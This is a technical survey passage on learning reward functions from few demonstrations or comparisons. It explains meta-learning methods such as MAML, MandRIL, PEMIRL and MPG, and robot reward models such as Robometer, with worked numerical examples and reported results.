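Suppose earlier people's weights on length follow a normal curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A new person's ratings alone give an estimate of 3, with a standard error of 1. Each source counts in proportion to one over its variance, so the prior counts four times as much as the ratings, and the combined estimate is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/5 = 1.4. With 16 times as many ratings, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the combined estimate rises to (4 × 1 + 16 × 3)/20 = 2.6.

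With few earlier tasks, θ is itself uncertain. Even if the team knew five people's weights exactly, its estimate of the standard deviation across the population would have an error of about 35%. With 200 people, the error would be about 5%. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, allow for this uncertainty by giving θ a prior of its own, called a hyperprior. Their simplest program learns from demonstrations as follows:

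1. Draw a shared distribution from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward function from that distribution and a number for how consistently the demonstrator acts.
3. Calculate how probable each task's demonstrated actions are under its draw, and multiply these probabilities across tasks.
4. Repeat many times, and average the drawn reward functions, weighted by these products.

Blind sampling soon becomes inefficient as tasks are added. If one draw in ten suits any given task, only one set in 10²⁰ suits all of 20 tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also describe a Metropolis–Hastings version. They find the usual formula for noisy actions hard to justify, and offer an alternative that puts a prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. This method first estimates which courses of action fit the demonstration, then gives more weight to reward functions under which those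 courses of action are close to optimal.

One test used small random environments, with a single 50-step demonstration per task. The hierarchical model led to better behaviour than a model that assumed one reward function for all the demonstrations. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-function model slowly got worse. The rewards came from the same kind of hierarchical distribution that the hierarchical model assumes, so the test supports the inference method more than the model's assumptions about real goals.

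### Learning a starting point

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf judged their model on the tasks that it had learned from. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from meta-learning, which uses earlier tasks to learn new ones efficiently. For a neural network, the average over all possible weights is also too expensive to calculate. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced, avoids it by learning only a starting point θ for the network's weights. Training repeats four steps:

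1. Pick a batch of earlier tasks, and split each task's data into a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt to each task by taking one or more gradient steps from θ on its support set. This is the inner update, and α is its step size:

$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights φᵢ on the query set.
4. Move the starting point so that the adapted weights would have done better. This is the outer update, with step size β:

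$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\phi_i)$$

A new task needs only the inner update. For reward functions, the loss L can be the Bradley–Terry loss on one person's comparisons or, as in the work of Xu and colleagues, the maximum-entropy loss on demonstrations. The outer update takes more computation than ordinary training because φᵢ depends on θ through a gradient, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that ignores them to reduce computation.

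A tiny network shows how this differs from training on everyone's pooled data. Let the reward be u × v × length, with length in hundreds of words, and suppose again that half the population has a weight of 2 on length and the other half −2. Pooled training has to make uv zero, but if v is 0, every value of u fits the data equally well.

MAML does increase u. Suppose it starts from v = 0, and a newcomer picks the longer of two answers that differ by 100 words. One step moves v to 0.5αu and leaves u unchanged, so each extra 100 words is worth 0.5αu². If α is 0.1 and u is 1, this value is 0.05, and the network gives a 51% chance that the person will pick the longer answer again. If u is 5.15, the value is 1.33 and the prediction is 79%, which is correct for this population. The outer update therefore increases u until one small step gives the right prediction. The network becomes sensitive to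 length even though the average person is neutral about it. This fits the suggestion by Barreto and colleagues that pooled training misses what people disagree about.

MAML can also produce something like the shared space of reward functions described earlier. *On the Subspace Structure of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2022) gives evidence that the adapted weights lie in a subspace with as few dimensions as the tasks allow. For waves that differ only in amplitude and phase, that means two dimensions, however many weights the network has.

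### Why a starting point acts like a prior

A few gradient steps can't move the weights far from θ, so the result is a compromise between θ and the new data. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, make this exact for linear regression with squared error. Stopping after k steps gives the most probable weights under a Gaussian (normal) prior centred on θ. With one weight and noise of variance 1, the variance of that prior is

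$$\frac{1}{h}\left[(1-\alpha h)^{-k}-1\right]$$

where h is the curvature of the loss and αh is between 0 and 1.

For the newcomer whose ratings suggested a weight of 3, the loss is ½(φ − 3)², so its curvature h is 1. Starting from θ = 1, one step with α = 0.2 covers a fifth of the distance to 3 and ends at 1.4, the same estimate as before. The formula gives a prior variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation. A second step would raise the implied standard deviation to 0.75. Unlike a real prior, the implied prior also depends on the curvature, and therefore on which questions the newcomer answers.

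The derivation requires a loss that is quadratic in the weights. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't quadratic, even when the reward function is linear, so the result is only approximate when the data are comparisons. In a deep network, the loss's curvature also changes with the weights. Grant and colleagues note that the adapted weights may not be the most probable in that case. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation coarse for deep networks.

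Standard MAML also outputs one set of adapted weights, with no measure of uncertainty. *Reducing Variance in Meta-Learning via Laplace Approximation for Regression Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a single point on a wave. Waves with many combinations of amplitude and phase pass through that point and are equally probable, but a single estimate keeps only one. Grant and colleagues add a Laplace approximation around the adapted weights, which lets them draw several plausible functions. When classifying images from one example per class, this raised accuracy only from 48.7% to 49.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points on each figure.

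### Networks that read the examples

A network can also take the support set as input and predict the answers in the query set, without taking gradient steps. The encoder in variational preference learning works this way. *Learning to Infer* (2026) studies networks that learn statistical inference from many simulated datasets. The distribution of training tasks has the mathematical role of a prior, but the rule the network learns need not be Bayesian.

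In principle, such a network can learn any rule for turning examples into predictions, but with too few training tasks it may learn one that fails on new tasks. MAML's rule is ordinary training, so, as Finn and colleagues point out, a team can keep training for more steps when the newcomer provides more data.

### When reward functions form clusters

In the population with weights of +2 and −2, the best single starting weight is 0 by symmetry, although nobody has a weight near 0. After a newcomer picks the longer answer once, their weight is +2 with probability 0.88, and they will repeat the choice with probability 0.79, compared with 0.70 under the normal prior from the last section. MAML can match the 0.79 by learning the right step size, but it then gets other predictions wrong.

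| Prior | Picks the longer answer again, 100 words apart | Picks the longer answer next, 200 words apart | Before any data, likes the middle of three lengths best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters (correct) | 79% | 87% | 12% |
| Normal, same mean and variance | 70% | 75% | 19% |
| Single starting point, best step size | 79% | 93% | 33% |

The three lengths in the last column are 100, 200 and 300 words. MAML's adapted weight of 1.33 gives an overconfident prediction for the 200-word gap because it does not account for the 12% chance that the person prefers short answers.

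Two starting points, at +2 and −2, would solve this. Averaging their predictions with weights of 0.88 and 0.12 gives the correct 79% and 87%. *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) trains several starting points with a form of expectation–maximisation. The method adapts each starting point to the task's support set, calculates how well each result fits, and then updates all the starting points on the query set, with more weight on those that fitted better. Another version uses a Dirichlet process prior to add starting points when new kinds of task appear. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of prior to leave the number of clusters open.

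Jerfel and colleagues got 49.6% to 51.5% accuracy on a standard image test using two to five starting points, compared with 48.7% for MAML. The margins of error overlap, and the researchers did not expect this benchmark to contain strong clusters.

*XB-MAML* (2024) describes two earlier methods that use multiple starting points. One picks the starting point with the smallest loss, and the other adapts all of them separately. XB-MAML itself starts from a linear combination of them. This covers tasks between the clusters, but in the length example, weights of 0.88 and 0.12 would give a combined starting point of 1.52, which again matches nobody.

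Vuorio, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning via Task-Aware Modulation*, combine MAML with a network that summarises the support set as a vector. The vector scales and shifts the activations in each layer of a second network. Ordinary gradient steps then adapt the second network to the task. The method can therefore tailor the starting point for those steps to each task without a fixed list of clusters.

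Their first test was to predict a curve from five noisy points. The curves came from up to five families, such as waves, straight lines and parabolas. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Method | 2 families | 3 families | 5 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.085 | 1.231 | 1.668 |
| Separate MAML for each family, told the right one | 0.433 | 0.713 | 1.082 |
| Network that only reads the examples | 0.362 | 0.548 | 0.898 |
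| Combined method | 0.336 | 0.444 | 0.868 |

Giving MAML each task's family removed much of its error, which is good evidence that a single starting point was a problem. The network that took the examples as input, with no gradient steps, had even lower error without being given the family. With five families, adding gradient steps to this network reduced its error by only 3%.

Separate starting points can also prevent tasks from sharing useful knowledge. On images from two datasets, with five examples per class, a single MAML model classified 77.8% correctly, compared with 73.1% for separate models and 78.7% for the combined method. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that the separate models overfit the datasets with fewer classes.

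In Vuorio and colleagues' reinforcement learning tests, the reward depended on the distance to a hidden goal, and the goals formed clusters. Of their tests, these most closely resemble a clustered set of reward functions, although the program was given the rewards and learned how to act. In a simple navigation task with four clusters, the combined method scored −209 and a single starting point scored −523, where higher is better. Training on one cluster alone gave −109. With six clusters, the gap between the first two methods shrank. They suggest that the extra clusters filled in the space between the others, which made a single starting point less of a handicap.

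### What the earlier tasks must provide

Even small tasks can reveal shared structure if the team knows which examples belong together. Suppose half the people rating answers give length a weight of +2 and the other half give it −2, with length measured in standard deviations from the average. Multiplying each rating by its answer's length gives an average of 0 across the population, the same as if nobody cared about length. But multiplying together two of these products, from different answers rated by the same person, gives an average of 4, because both weights square to 4.

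Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, use this fact to find the features that matter from many tasks with as few as two examples each. They assume that each task has one of k possible sets of weights. Their program groups some medium-sized tasks into clusters and uses small tasks to refine the estimate for each cluster. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the medium-sized tasks need about √k examples each. Once the clusters are roughly known, about log k examples are enough to assign a new task to one of them. Going from 4 clusters to 100 multiplies √k by 5 and log k by about 3.3. These results are for numerical ratings and linear functions, so they are only a rough guide for comparisons and neural networks.

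The earlier questions also have to vary. If everyone in the length example twice compares answers that differ by 100 words, they make the same choice both times in 79% of cases. A normal distribution of weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.4 would also produce 79%, so the team couldn't tell it from two clusters. Asking three times doesn't help. If each person is asked four times, all four choices agree in 60% of cases with two clusters and 62% under the normal distribution. Answers that differ by 300 words separate the two priors much better. When asked twice, people repeat those choices more than 99% of the time if there are two clusters, but only 92% under the normal distribution, which includes people who barely care about length.

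A prior learned from tasks that are too similar to one another can make estimates for a new task worse. If earlier people's weights had averaged 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the newcomer whose ratings suggested 3 would get an estimate of 1.02, and raising it to 2 would take 100 times as many ratings. If the newcomer's weight really is 3, this is negative transfer.

The usual guarantee for meta-learning assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. When this assumption fails, a cluster prior that was correct for the earlier tasks can make confident but wrong predictions. Suppose everyone in a population has a weight on length of either +2 or −2. A new person who doesn't care about length joins and, by chance, picks the longer answer six times out of ten. The two-cluster prior then gives a 98% probability that their weight is +2 and an 87% probability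 that they will pick the longer answer next time. A normal prior with the same mean and variance puts the probability of that next choice at 59%, much closer to the true 50%.

Meta-learning can still help on tasks outside the training distribution. *Meta-learning for cosmological emulation* (2025) used MAML to train a network to approximate slow calculations about the distribution of galaxies. A network trained from scratch needed 80 times as many examples to match it on familiar kinds of input, and 40 times as many on an unfamiliar distribution with three peaks. This is encouraging, but the laws of physics are the same for all of these tasks, while two people's preferences may have little in common.

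*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes measuring transfer by leaving whole tasks out of training and then adapting the model to each one from a small support set. Leaving out tasks at random tests how well the prior works for new people similar to those in training. To estimate how well it works for a different kind of person, a team has to leave out an entire group, such as everyone who prefers short answers, and compare the adapted model with one trained from scratch on the same few examples.

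## Inferring a reward function from a few demonstrations

Someone shows a robot how to fetch a cup from the left-hand corner of a room. A reward for reaching the cup explains the demonstration, and so does a reward for reaching that corner. Either reward would lead the robot to repeat the demonstration perfectly, but if somebody moved the cup, the second would still send the robot to the corner. More demonstrations with the cup in that corner wouldn't show which reward is right, but demonstrations of other tasks could help by showing that people usually want the robot to reach objects rather than corners.

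Xu and colleagues built MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning) on this idea. It applies MAML to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and uses a neural network to calculate rewards from images.

### How MandRIL works

Each training task comes with several demonstrations, which the program splits into a support set and a query set. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, and its gradient compares two sets of visit counts:

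$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta)=\frac{\partial r_\theta}{\partial\theta}\,\big(\mathbb E[\mu]-\mu_D\big)$$

Here μ_D is how often, on average, the demonstrator took each action in each situation, and E[μ] is the model's prediction of this frequency under the current reward function r.

Suppose a corridor forks, both ends start with a reward of 0, and the demonstrator goes left. The model gives each end 0.5 expected visits, while the demonstration has one visit to the left end and none to the right. A step of size 1 therefore raises the left reward to 0.5 and lowers the right one to −0.5. The model now gives the left turn a probability of 73%, so the next correction is smaller.

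In a network, the factor ∂r/∂θ converts these corrections into changes to the weights. If the left end has a cup and a window, the same correction could raise the reward for cups or for windows, depending on which features the network is most sensitive to with its initial weights. MandRIL learns these initial weights as MAML does, by minimising the loss on the query demonstrations after adaptation. If cups are often the goal in the training tasks and windows never are, initial weights that make the network sensitive to cups give a lower query loss.

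Calculating E[μ] takes the most computation. The program has to work out the best noisy plan from every state under the current reward, then follow that plan forward to count the expected visits, and it has to repeat both steps whenever the reward changes. With 16 tasks in a batch and three adaptation steps, one of the settings Xu and colleagues tried, each update of the starting point takes 16 × (3 + 1) = 64 rounds of planning. The program also has to differentiate through the planning, because changing the starting point changes the expected visits. The formula Xu and colleagues use for this includes only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that state, although a state's reward generally affects visits to other states too.

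This kind of planning requires a finite list of states and known dynamics (the probability of each result of each action). Both are available on a grid, but rarely for a real robot arm.

### Rearranged objects and unfamiliar houses

The first experiment used SpriteWorld, a set of grid maps with pictures from the game StarCraft. Each task had one goal object and two obstacles, and the demonstrator preferred dirt to grass. After learning from demonstrations on one map, the program had to plan on a second map with the same objects in different places.

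With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL did better than the other methods, even when the objects had never appeared in training. A network trained from scratch on the new task caught up at about 20 demonstrations. A reward function pre-trained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned did worse than one trained from scratch, which is negative transfer. One likely reason is that each object was an obstacle twice as often as a goal, so the network learned from the pooled tasks to avoid all of them.

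In SpriteWorld, MandRIL was trained on unusually good data. To save computation, Xu and colleagues calculated the expert's visit counts for the 1,000 training tasks from the true rewards, which is like having unlimited demonstrations of each task. MandRIL had only a few demonstrations of each new task.

The second experiment took place in simulated houses. In some tasks the program had to reach an object or a room, and in others it also had to pick something up and carry it elsewhere. There were 1,004 training tasks, and each new task came with five demonstrations. The table gives the success rate of the best plan under each learned reward function.

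| Method | Fetch and carry | Navigation | All new tasks, familiar houses | All tasks, unfamiliar houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Training from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 82.6% |

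Pre-training again caused negative transfer, with a success rate of 60.8% compared with 65.4% for training from scratch. MandRIL's gain came mainly from the harder fetch-and-carry tasks. Its success rate before adaptation was 20.7%, so the demonstrations supplied most of the information about each new task.

However, the 77.3% is inconsistent with the rest of the table. The other methods' totals for familiar houses are almost exactly the average of their two scores, and the same average for MandRIL would be about 72%. That would put it 6 points ahead of training from scratch instead of 12. The images were also easier than a camera's, since the class of every object was already marked.

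### Keeping tasks close to their average

A simpler approach skips the search for a starting point. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit all the tasks together and penalise reward weights that are far from the average across tasks:

$$L_i(\theta_i)=-\sum_j\log P\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\mid\theta_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta_i-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

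Here τᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th demonstration of task i, and a larger λ makes the tasks' reward functions more similar. The penalty corresponds to a normal prior whose mean the program estimates as it goes. Li and Burdick (2017) had used a similar penalty in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* to keep each of a person's reward functions close to a shared baseline.

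Gleave and Habryka tested their penalty on a 9 by 9 grid with three reward functions, one favouring silver, one gold, and one both. The program had 1,000 demonstrations for each of two of them and between 1 and 100 for the third. It found a near-optimal reward function for the third after two demonstrations in all five runs, and after one in the best run. Without demonstrations from the other tasks, even the best run needed 50 or more. Pooling all the demonstrations worked for the reward function that favoured both metals but never earned a positive reward on either of the others.

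The program learned a separate reward for every square and had no information about what the squares contained. That made the task harder, but it also means the result applies only to this map. If someone moved the gold, the learned reward would stay where the gold used to be.

The penalty acts as a prior with a single peak, so it suits clustered tasks badly. In the experiment, the weakest and strongest of three penalty strengths both gave results that varied a lot between runs when there were few demonstrations.

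### Inferring an unlabelled task

MandRIL and the penalty both need labels showing which demonstrations belong to the same task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, a method that doesn't need these labels. In its graphical model, a diagram of what depends on what, each demonstration has a hidden task variable m, such as the position of the goal. The reward function r(s, a, m) depends on the state s, the action a and m, and the demonstrator produces a trajectory τ by acting on that reward. PEMIRL is given only the trajectories.

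It trains an inference network q(m | τ) to estimate the task from a demonstration, a reward network f(s, a, m), and a policy, which is a network that picks actions. Nothing so far forces the reward network to use m. It could ignore the variable and learn one average reward for all tasks, much as variational preference learning can ignore a person's vector. PEMIRL therefore rewards high mutual information between m and the trajectories that the reward function leads to. The exact quantity is hard to calculate, so the program maximises a substitute that differs from a lower bound on it only by a constant:

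$$\mathcal L_{\text{info}}=\mathbb E_{m,\ \tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid m)}\big[\log q(m\mid\tau)\big]$$

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the reward ignores m, the trajectories contain no information about m, and the best possible value is ln ½, or −0.69. If each m leads to a different side, the inference network can recover m perfectly and the best possible value rises to 0.

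PEMIRL also avoids MandRIL's repeated planning by using adversarial IRL. The policy acts in a simulator while a classifier built from the reward network tries to distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's:

$$D(s,a,m)=\frac{e^{f(s,a,m)}}{e^{f(s,a,m)}+\pi(a\mid s,m)}$$

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The policy learns to produce behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's, while the reward network learns to tell the two apart. This method needs no formula for the dynamics, but it needs a simulator in which the policy can practise every training task.

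A year earlier, Gleave and Habryka had tested adversarial IRL on a car in a valley with a flag on each hill, choosing the goal flag at random in each episode. The right reward function is simple, but good behaviour has two modes, driving left and driving right. Ordinary adversarial IRL couldn't reliably learn the task from 100 demonstrations, so a meta-learning version built on it failed as well. In PEMIRL, the task variable can indicate which way to go, so the policy doesn't have to cover both modes at once.

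Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems, giving it one demonstration of each new task. They also changed two of the environments after the demonstration, moving the barrier in a maze and disabling two legs of a four-legged "ant". Higher scores are better.

| Method | Original maze | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 331 |
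| Imitation with an inferred task | −6.7 | −28.6 | −28 |
| PEMIRL, original policy | −7.4 | −28.9 | −47 |
| PEMIRL, new policy trained on its reward | n/a | −9.0 | 153 |

In the original maze, PEMIRL had no advantage over imitation. When the barrier moved, its policy failed as badly as the other policies because it still steered towards the old opening. The reward function it had inferred was still correct, though, so a new policy trained on that function found the new route around the barrier. In separate runs with the moved barrier, removing the mutual-information term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2.

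The maze result is stronger evidence of transfer than the ant result. The maze had 100 training goals and 30 new ones, while the ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so its demonstration only had to indicate which of two familiar goals was intended. One demonstration was enough to infer the reward, but learning to act on it in the changed maze took another 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million when learning from the true reward.

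### Concentrating on one new task

Practising every earlier task is often impossible. A team may have recordings of robots cleaning many different homes, but it can't rebuild the homes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, address this case with a method called MPG, which uses recordings of related tasks but practises only the new one. Its reward has two parts:

$$\tilde R=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

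The first part, d, is a classifier that receives a demonstration and one action, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would take that action. It trains on all the recorded tasks, so it can learn what stays the same in expert behaviour when objects and tables move. It may give almost no guidance once the robot has strayed far from anything an expert would do.

The second part fills that gap. The function p estimates how far a state is from the nearest expert state. Training fixes p at 0 in the demonstrated states and pushes it up elsewhere, but penalises rises of more than a small amount ζ per step. With ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, the values Liu and Zhang used, a state ten steps from expert behaviour has a p of about 0.01, and each step back towards it earns a reward of 0.1. This part is close to potential shaping, so it mainly helps the robot learn faster and has little effect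 on which behaviour is best.

On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of each, MPG succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. The best single alternative, an imitation method, averaged 40.7%. PEMIRL averaged 11.0%, but the comparison is harsh because it had to learn all the tasks within a fixed amount of training, and its policy didn't start from imitation as the others did. Liu and Zhang attribute the low score to how demanding meta-training is, so it is weak evidence of how good PEMIRL's reward would be with more training.

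MPG needed few earlier tasks. In block stacking, performance improved as the number rose from two to four, then levelled off. The main drawback is that the reward function trains alongside the policy and can't train a new policy from scratch, so MPG produces a working policy more than a reusable reward function. An earlier method that trained a similar classifier in advance and then froze it averaged only 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting the classifier's mistakes. MPG keeps correcting such mistakes during practice.

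### Reward models for robots in general

Much recent work skips fitting a reward function to each new task and instead uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, to score a robot's progress from video. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, find that most such models receive the goal as a written instruction. Demonstrations and goal images can convey physical details that are hard to put into words, but models that use them can be sensitive to changes in camera angle, robot or room layout.

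*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Given an instruction and a video so far, the model estimates how much of the task is complete. In successful demonstrations, the training target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed, so halfway through counts as 0.5. This target doesn't suit failed attempts, which may make progress and then lose it, so the paper also trains the model to pick the better of two videos. This lets it learn from failures that nobody has scored. Some of the worse videos are successful ones played partly in reverse.

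In their own tests on scenes outside the training data, Robometer's developers found that its scores ranked trajectories 14% better on average than earlier models and were 32% better at distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones. They also found that robots that learned from its scores succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. *ProcVLM* (2026), which introduces a competing model, found that Robometer's scores were finer-grained but that it was weaker at putting the stages of unfamiliar tasks in order.

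Other models need more than an instruction. Liang and colleagues note that Robo-Dopamine requires a goal image and fine-tuning on one example of the task, and *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes ReWiND as learning from a few demonstrations. *TOPReward* (2026), by contrast, requires no reward training. Its reward is the probability that an existing model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the task is complete. Using this reward on one real robot task raised success from 7 out of 10 trials to 10 out of 10, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

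Accuracy still varies a lot between settings. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on rating robot videos from 1 to 5. Its own fine-tuned model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. But the fine-tuned model's error reached 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. On another set of videos, its error was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse overall. The general-purpose models named here date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

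These models also solve a narrower problem than inverse reinforcement learning does. They give the same video and instruction the same score whoever gave the instruction, so if Ann wants the table cleared quickly and Bob wants it cleared quietly, each has to say so in the instruction. Robometer predicts a probability for each of ten levels of progress, partly so that it can represent several peaks, but it then outputs the mean level. If it puts half the probability on the task being 10% complete and half on 90%, the robot receives a reward of 0.5.

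| Method | Needed for a new task | Earlier tasks | Task labels | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty towards the average | 1–2 demonstrations | 2 | Yes | Known dynamics, finite states |
| MandRIL | 5 demonstrations (houses) | About 1,000 | Yes | Known dynamics, finite states |
| PEMIRL | 1 demonstration | 100 (2 for the ant) | No | Practice in every task |
| MPG | 2–25 demonstrations | 3–10 | Yes | Practice in the new task only |
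| Robometer | An instruction | Over 1 million trajectories | Written instructions | None for scoring videos |

The numbers in the table describe the experiments, not the minimum each method requires. A small laboratory with a few sets of recordings could use MPG. It could not train its own Robometer, but it could download the model that Liang and colleagues have released.

### Checking with the objects moved

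A reward function can mistakenly reward reaching the corner where a cup sits instead of reaching the cup, and the error won't show until the cup is moved. In SpriteWorld, every method did well on the map it had learned from once it had enough demonstrations, and the alternatives to MandRIL failed only after the objects moved. A team should therefore always test on a new layout, moving one object at a time. If the robot goes to where the cup used to be, the reward function may have learned a position.

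Alternatively, the policy may be out of date, as in PEMIRL's maze. To tell which is at fault, the team can train a new policy on the same reward function in the new layout. If the new policy reaches the cup, the reward function was right. If it still goes to the empty corner, the team needs demonstrations with the cup in other places.

The team can test a model that scores videos without running a robot. They can give it recordings of failed attempts, or successful videos paired with the wrong instruction, and its progress estimates should stay low. *D&A* (2026) reports that existing models often fail the first check by assigning progress to failed attempts. It proposes having a model describe what happens in the video, then grade that description against a written rubric. In the paper's own tests, this method matched or beat models trained specifically to assign rewards.

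## Adapting a reward model to a new person or task from a few comparisons

A neural reward network that learns a robot task from comparisons usually needs thousands of them. PEBBLE, an earlier method, used up to 50,000 on some simulated tasks. That is too many for a person to answer, so a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) cut the number of comparisons about twentyfold by first training the network on other tasks.

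They used MAML, which learns a good starting point for later adaptation, on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. The data were comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Learning a new task then repeats four steps:

1. The robot practises, and the program picks pairs of clips on which three copies of the reward network disagree most.
2. The person chooses the better clip in each pair.
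3. The program resets the network to its pre-trained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far.
4. The robot goes back to practising with the new rewards.

A version that started from the same weights but kept training the network without the reset in step 3 generally did worse.

With 200 to 2,500 artificial answers per task, the robot reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the six new tasks. On five, it eventually did as well as a robot trained on the true reward. However, the method reduces only the number of questions needed for the new task. Pre-training used 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each earlier task, or 1.5 million in total. Generating these answers takes very little work when a program already contains the earlier reward functions, but collecting them from people would be infeasible.

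Hejna and Sadigh also trained simulated robots with 36 to 100 human answers per task, most of them from one expert. The pairs the networks disagreed on often looked identical to people, so they let people skip questions and picked more of the pairs at random. When four people each gave 48 answers on one task, the results got worse once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

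On a real robot arm, with reward functions and policies learned in simulation, the method beat PEBBLE on all four targets. With the method, the arm stopped about 6 cm from its two reaching targets on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. But its average error on every target was still above the researchers' limit for success, which was 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

They expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they did not test this. Their test with a running robot was much easier, because the target speed of 1.5 metres per second was in the middle of the range used for pre-training, which covered ten speeds from 0.25 to 2.75. The problem may have appeared in a door-closing task, where slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it, but the pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle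 first.

### Each person as a task

For a chatbot, each person can be a task. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which, like LoRe, models each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base reward functions. It uses only two base functions and learns the weights that every new person starts with.

Suppose a newcomer prefers answer a to answer b, and the model had given that choice a probability of p. If base function k scores a higher than b by dₖ, one gradient step of size α changes its weight from w₀ₖ to

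$$w_k=w_{0k}+\alpha\,(1-p)\,d_k$$

Suppose both starting weights are 1, and a scores 1 higher than b on the first base function and 1 lower on the second. The model then gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses a, an update with α = 0.5 changes the weights to 1.25 and 0.75, and the predicted chance of choosing a over b rises to 62%.

Training follows MAML, using 10% of each earlier person's comparisons as the support set and the other 90% as the query set. The outer update changes both the base functions and the starting weights.

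The method also pays more attention to people whom the adapted model fits badly. If a person's loss after adaptation is L, the program multiplies it by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-\tau)/\gamma}}$$

where τ is a threshold set by the losses of the people in the same batch, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and used batches of two people. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is halfway between, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40.

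A high loss can mean that someone has unusual tastes or that they answer carelessly. Someone who picks at random has an expected loss of at least 0.69 however good the model is, so the rule may give extra weight to a person whose answers are uninformative.

### Networks and prompts that read the answers

Other methods keep all the weights fixed and give the newcomer's answers to the model as input. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small transformer to do this for survey questions. A language model first turns each question and possible answer into a list of numbers. The transformer receives some of these lists, along with the share of a group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for other questions. It trains on many groups, with the questions split at random each time into examples and questions to predict. The order of the examples does not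 affect its predictions.

With 15 or 20 example questions from a new group, its predictions for groups of Americans scored 7.1% higher on average than the next best method's, and 8.4% higher for people from different countries. The score measures how close the predicted shares are to the real ones. One competing method fine-tuned the language model to read the same examples. In the test on countries, this took about 4.7 times as long as training the transformer, although it trained only small matrices added to the model. Putting the examples in the prompt made predictions worse than giving no examples, but the language models were small ones from 2023.

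These results are about multiple-choice answers, and Zhao and colleagues leave free text to future work. Predicting the share of a group that chooses each answer keeps disagreement within the group visible. If 60% choose one answer and 40% another, a good prediction is 60:40. But a chatbot that used these shares as rewards and maximised them would give everyone in the group the majority's answer.

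The transformer follows the design of a neural process, a network that learns to turn a set of examples into a function. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) uses neural processes to adapt both reward models and language models to people whose context nobody recorded. The simplest neural processes encode each example separately and average the results, which discards the number of examples. Someone who picks the longer answer in 3 of 4 comparisons can therefore look the same as someone who does so in 30 of 40, although the second record is much stronger evidence. Giving the network the number of examples as an extra input would fix this.

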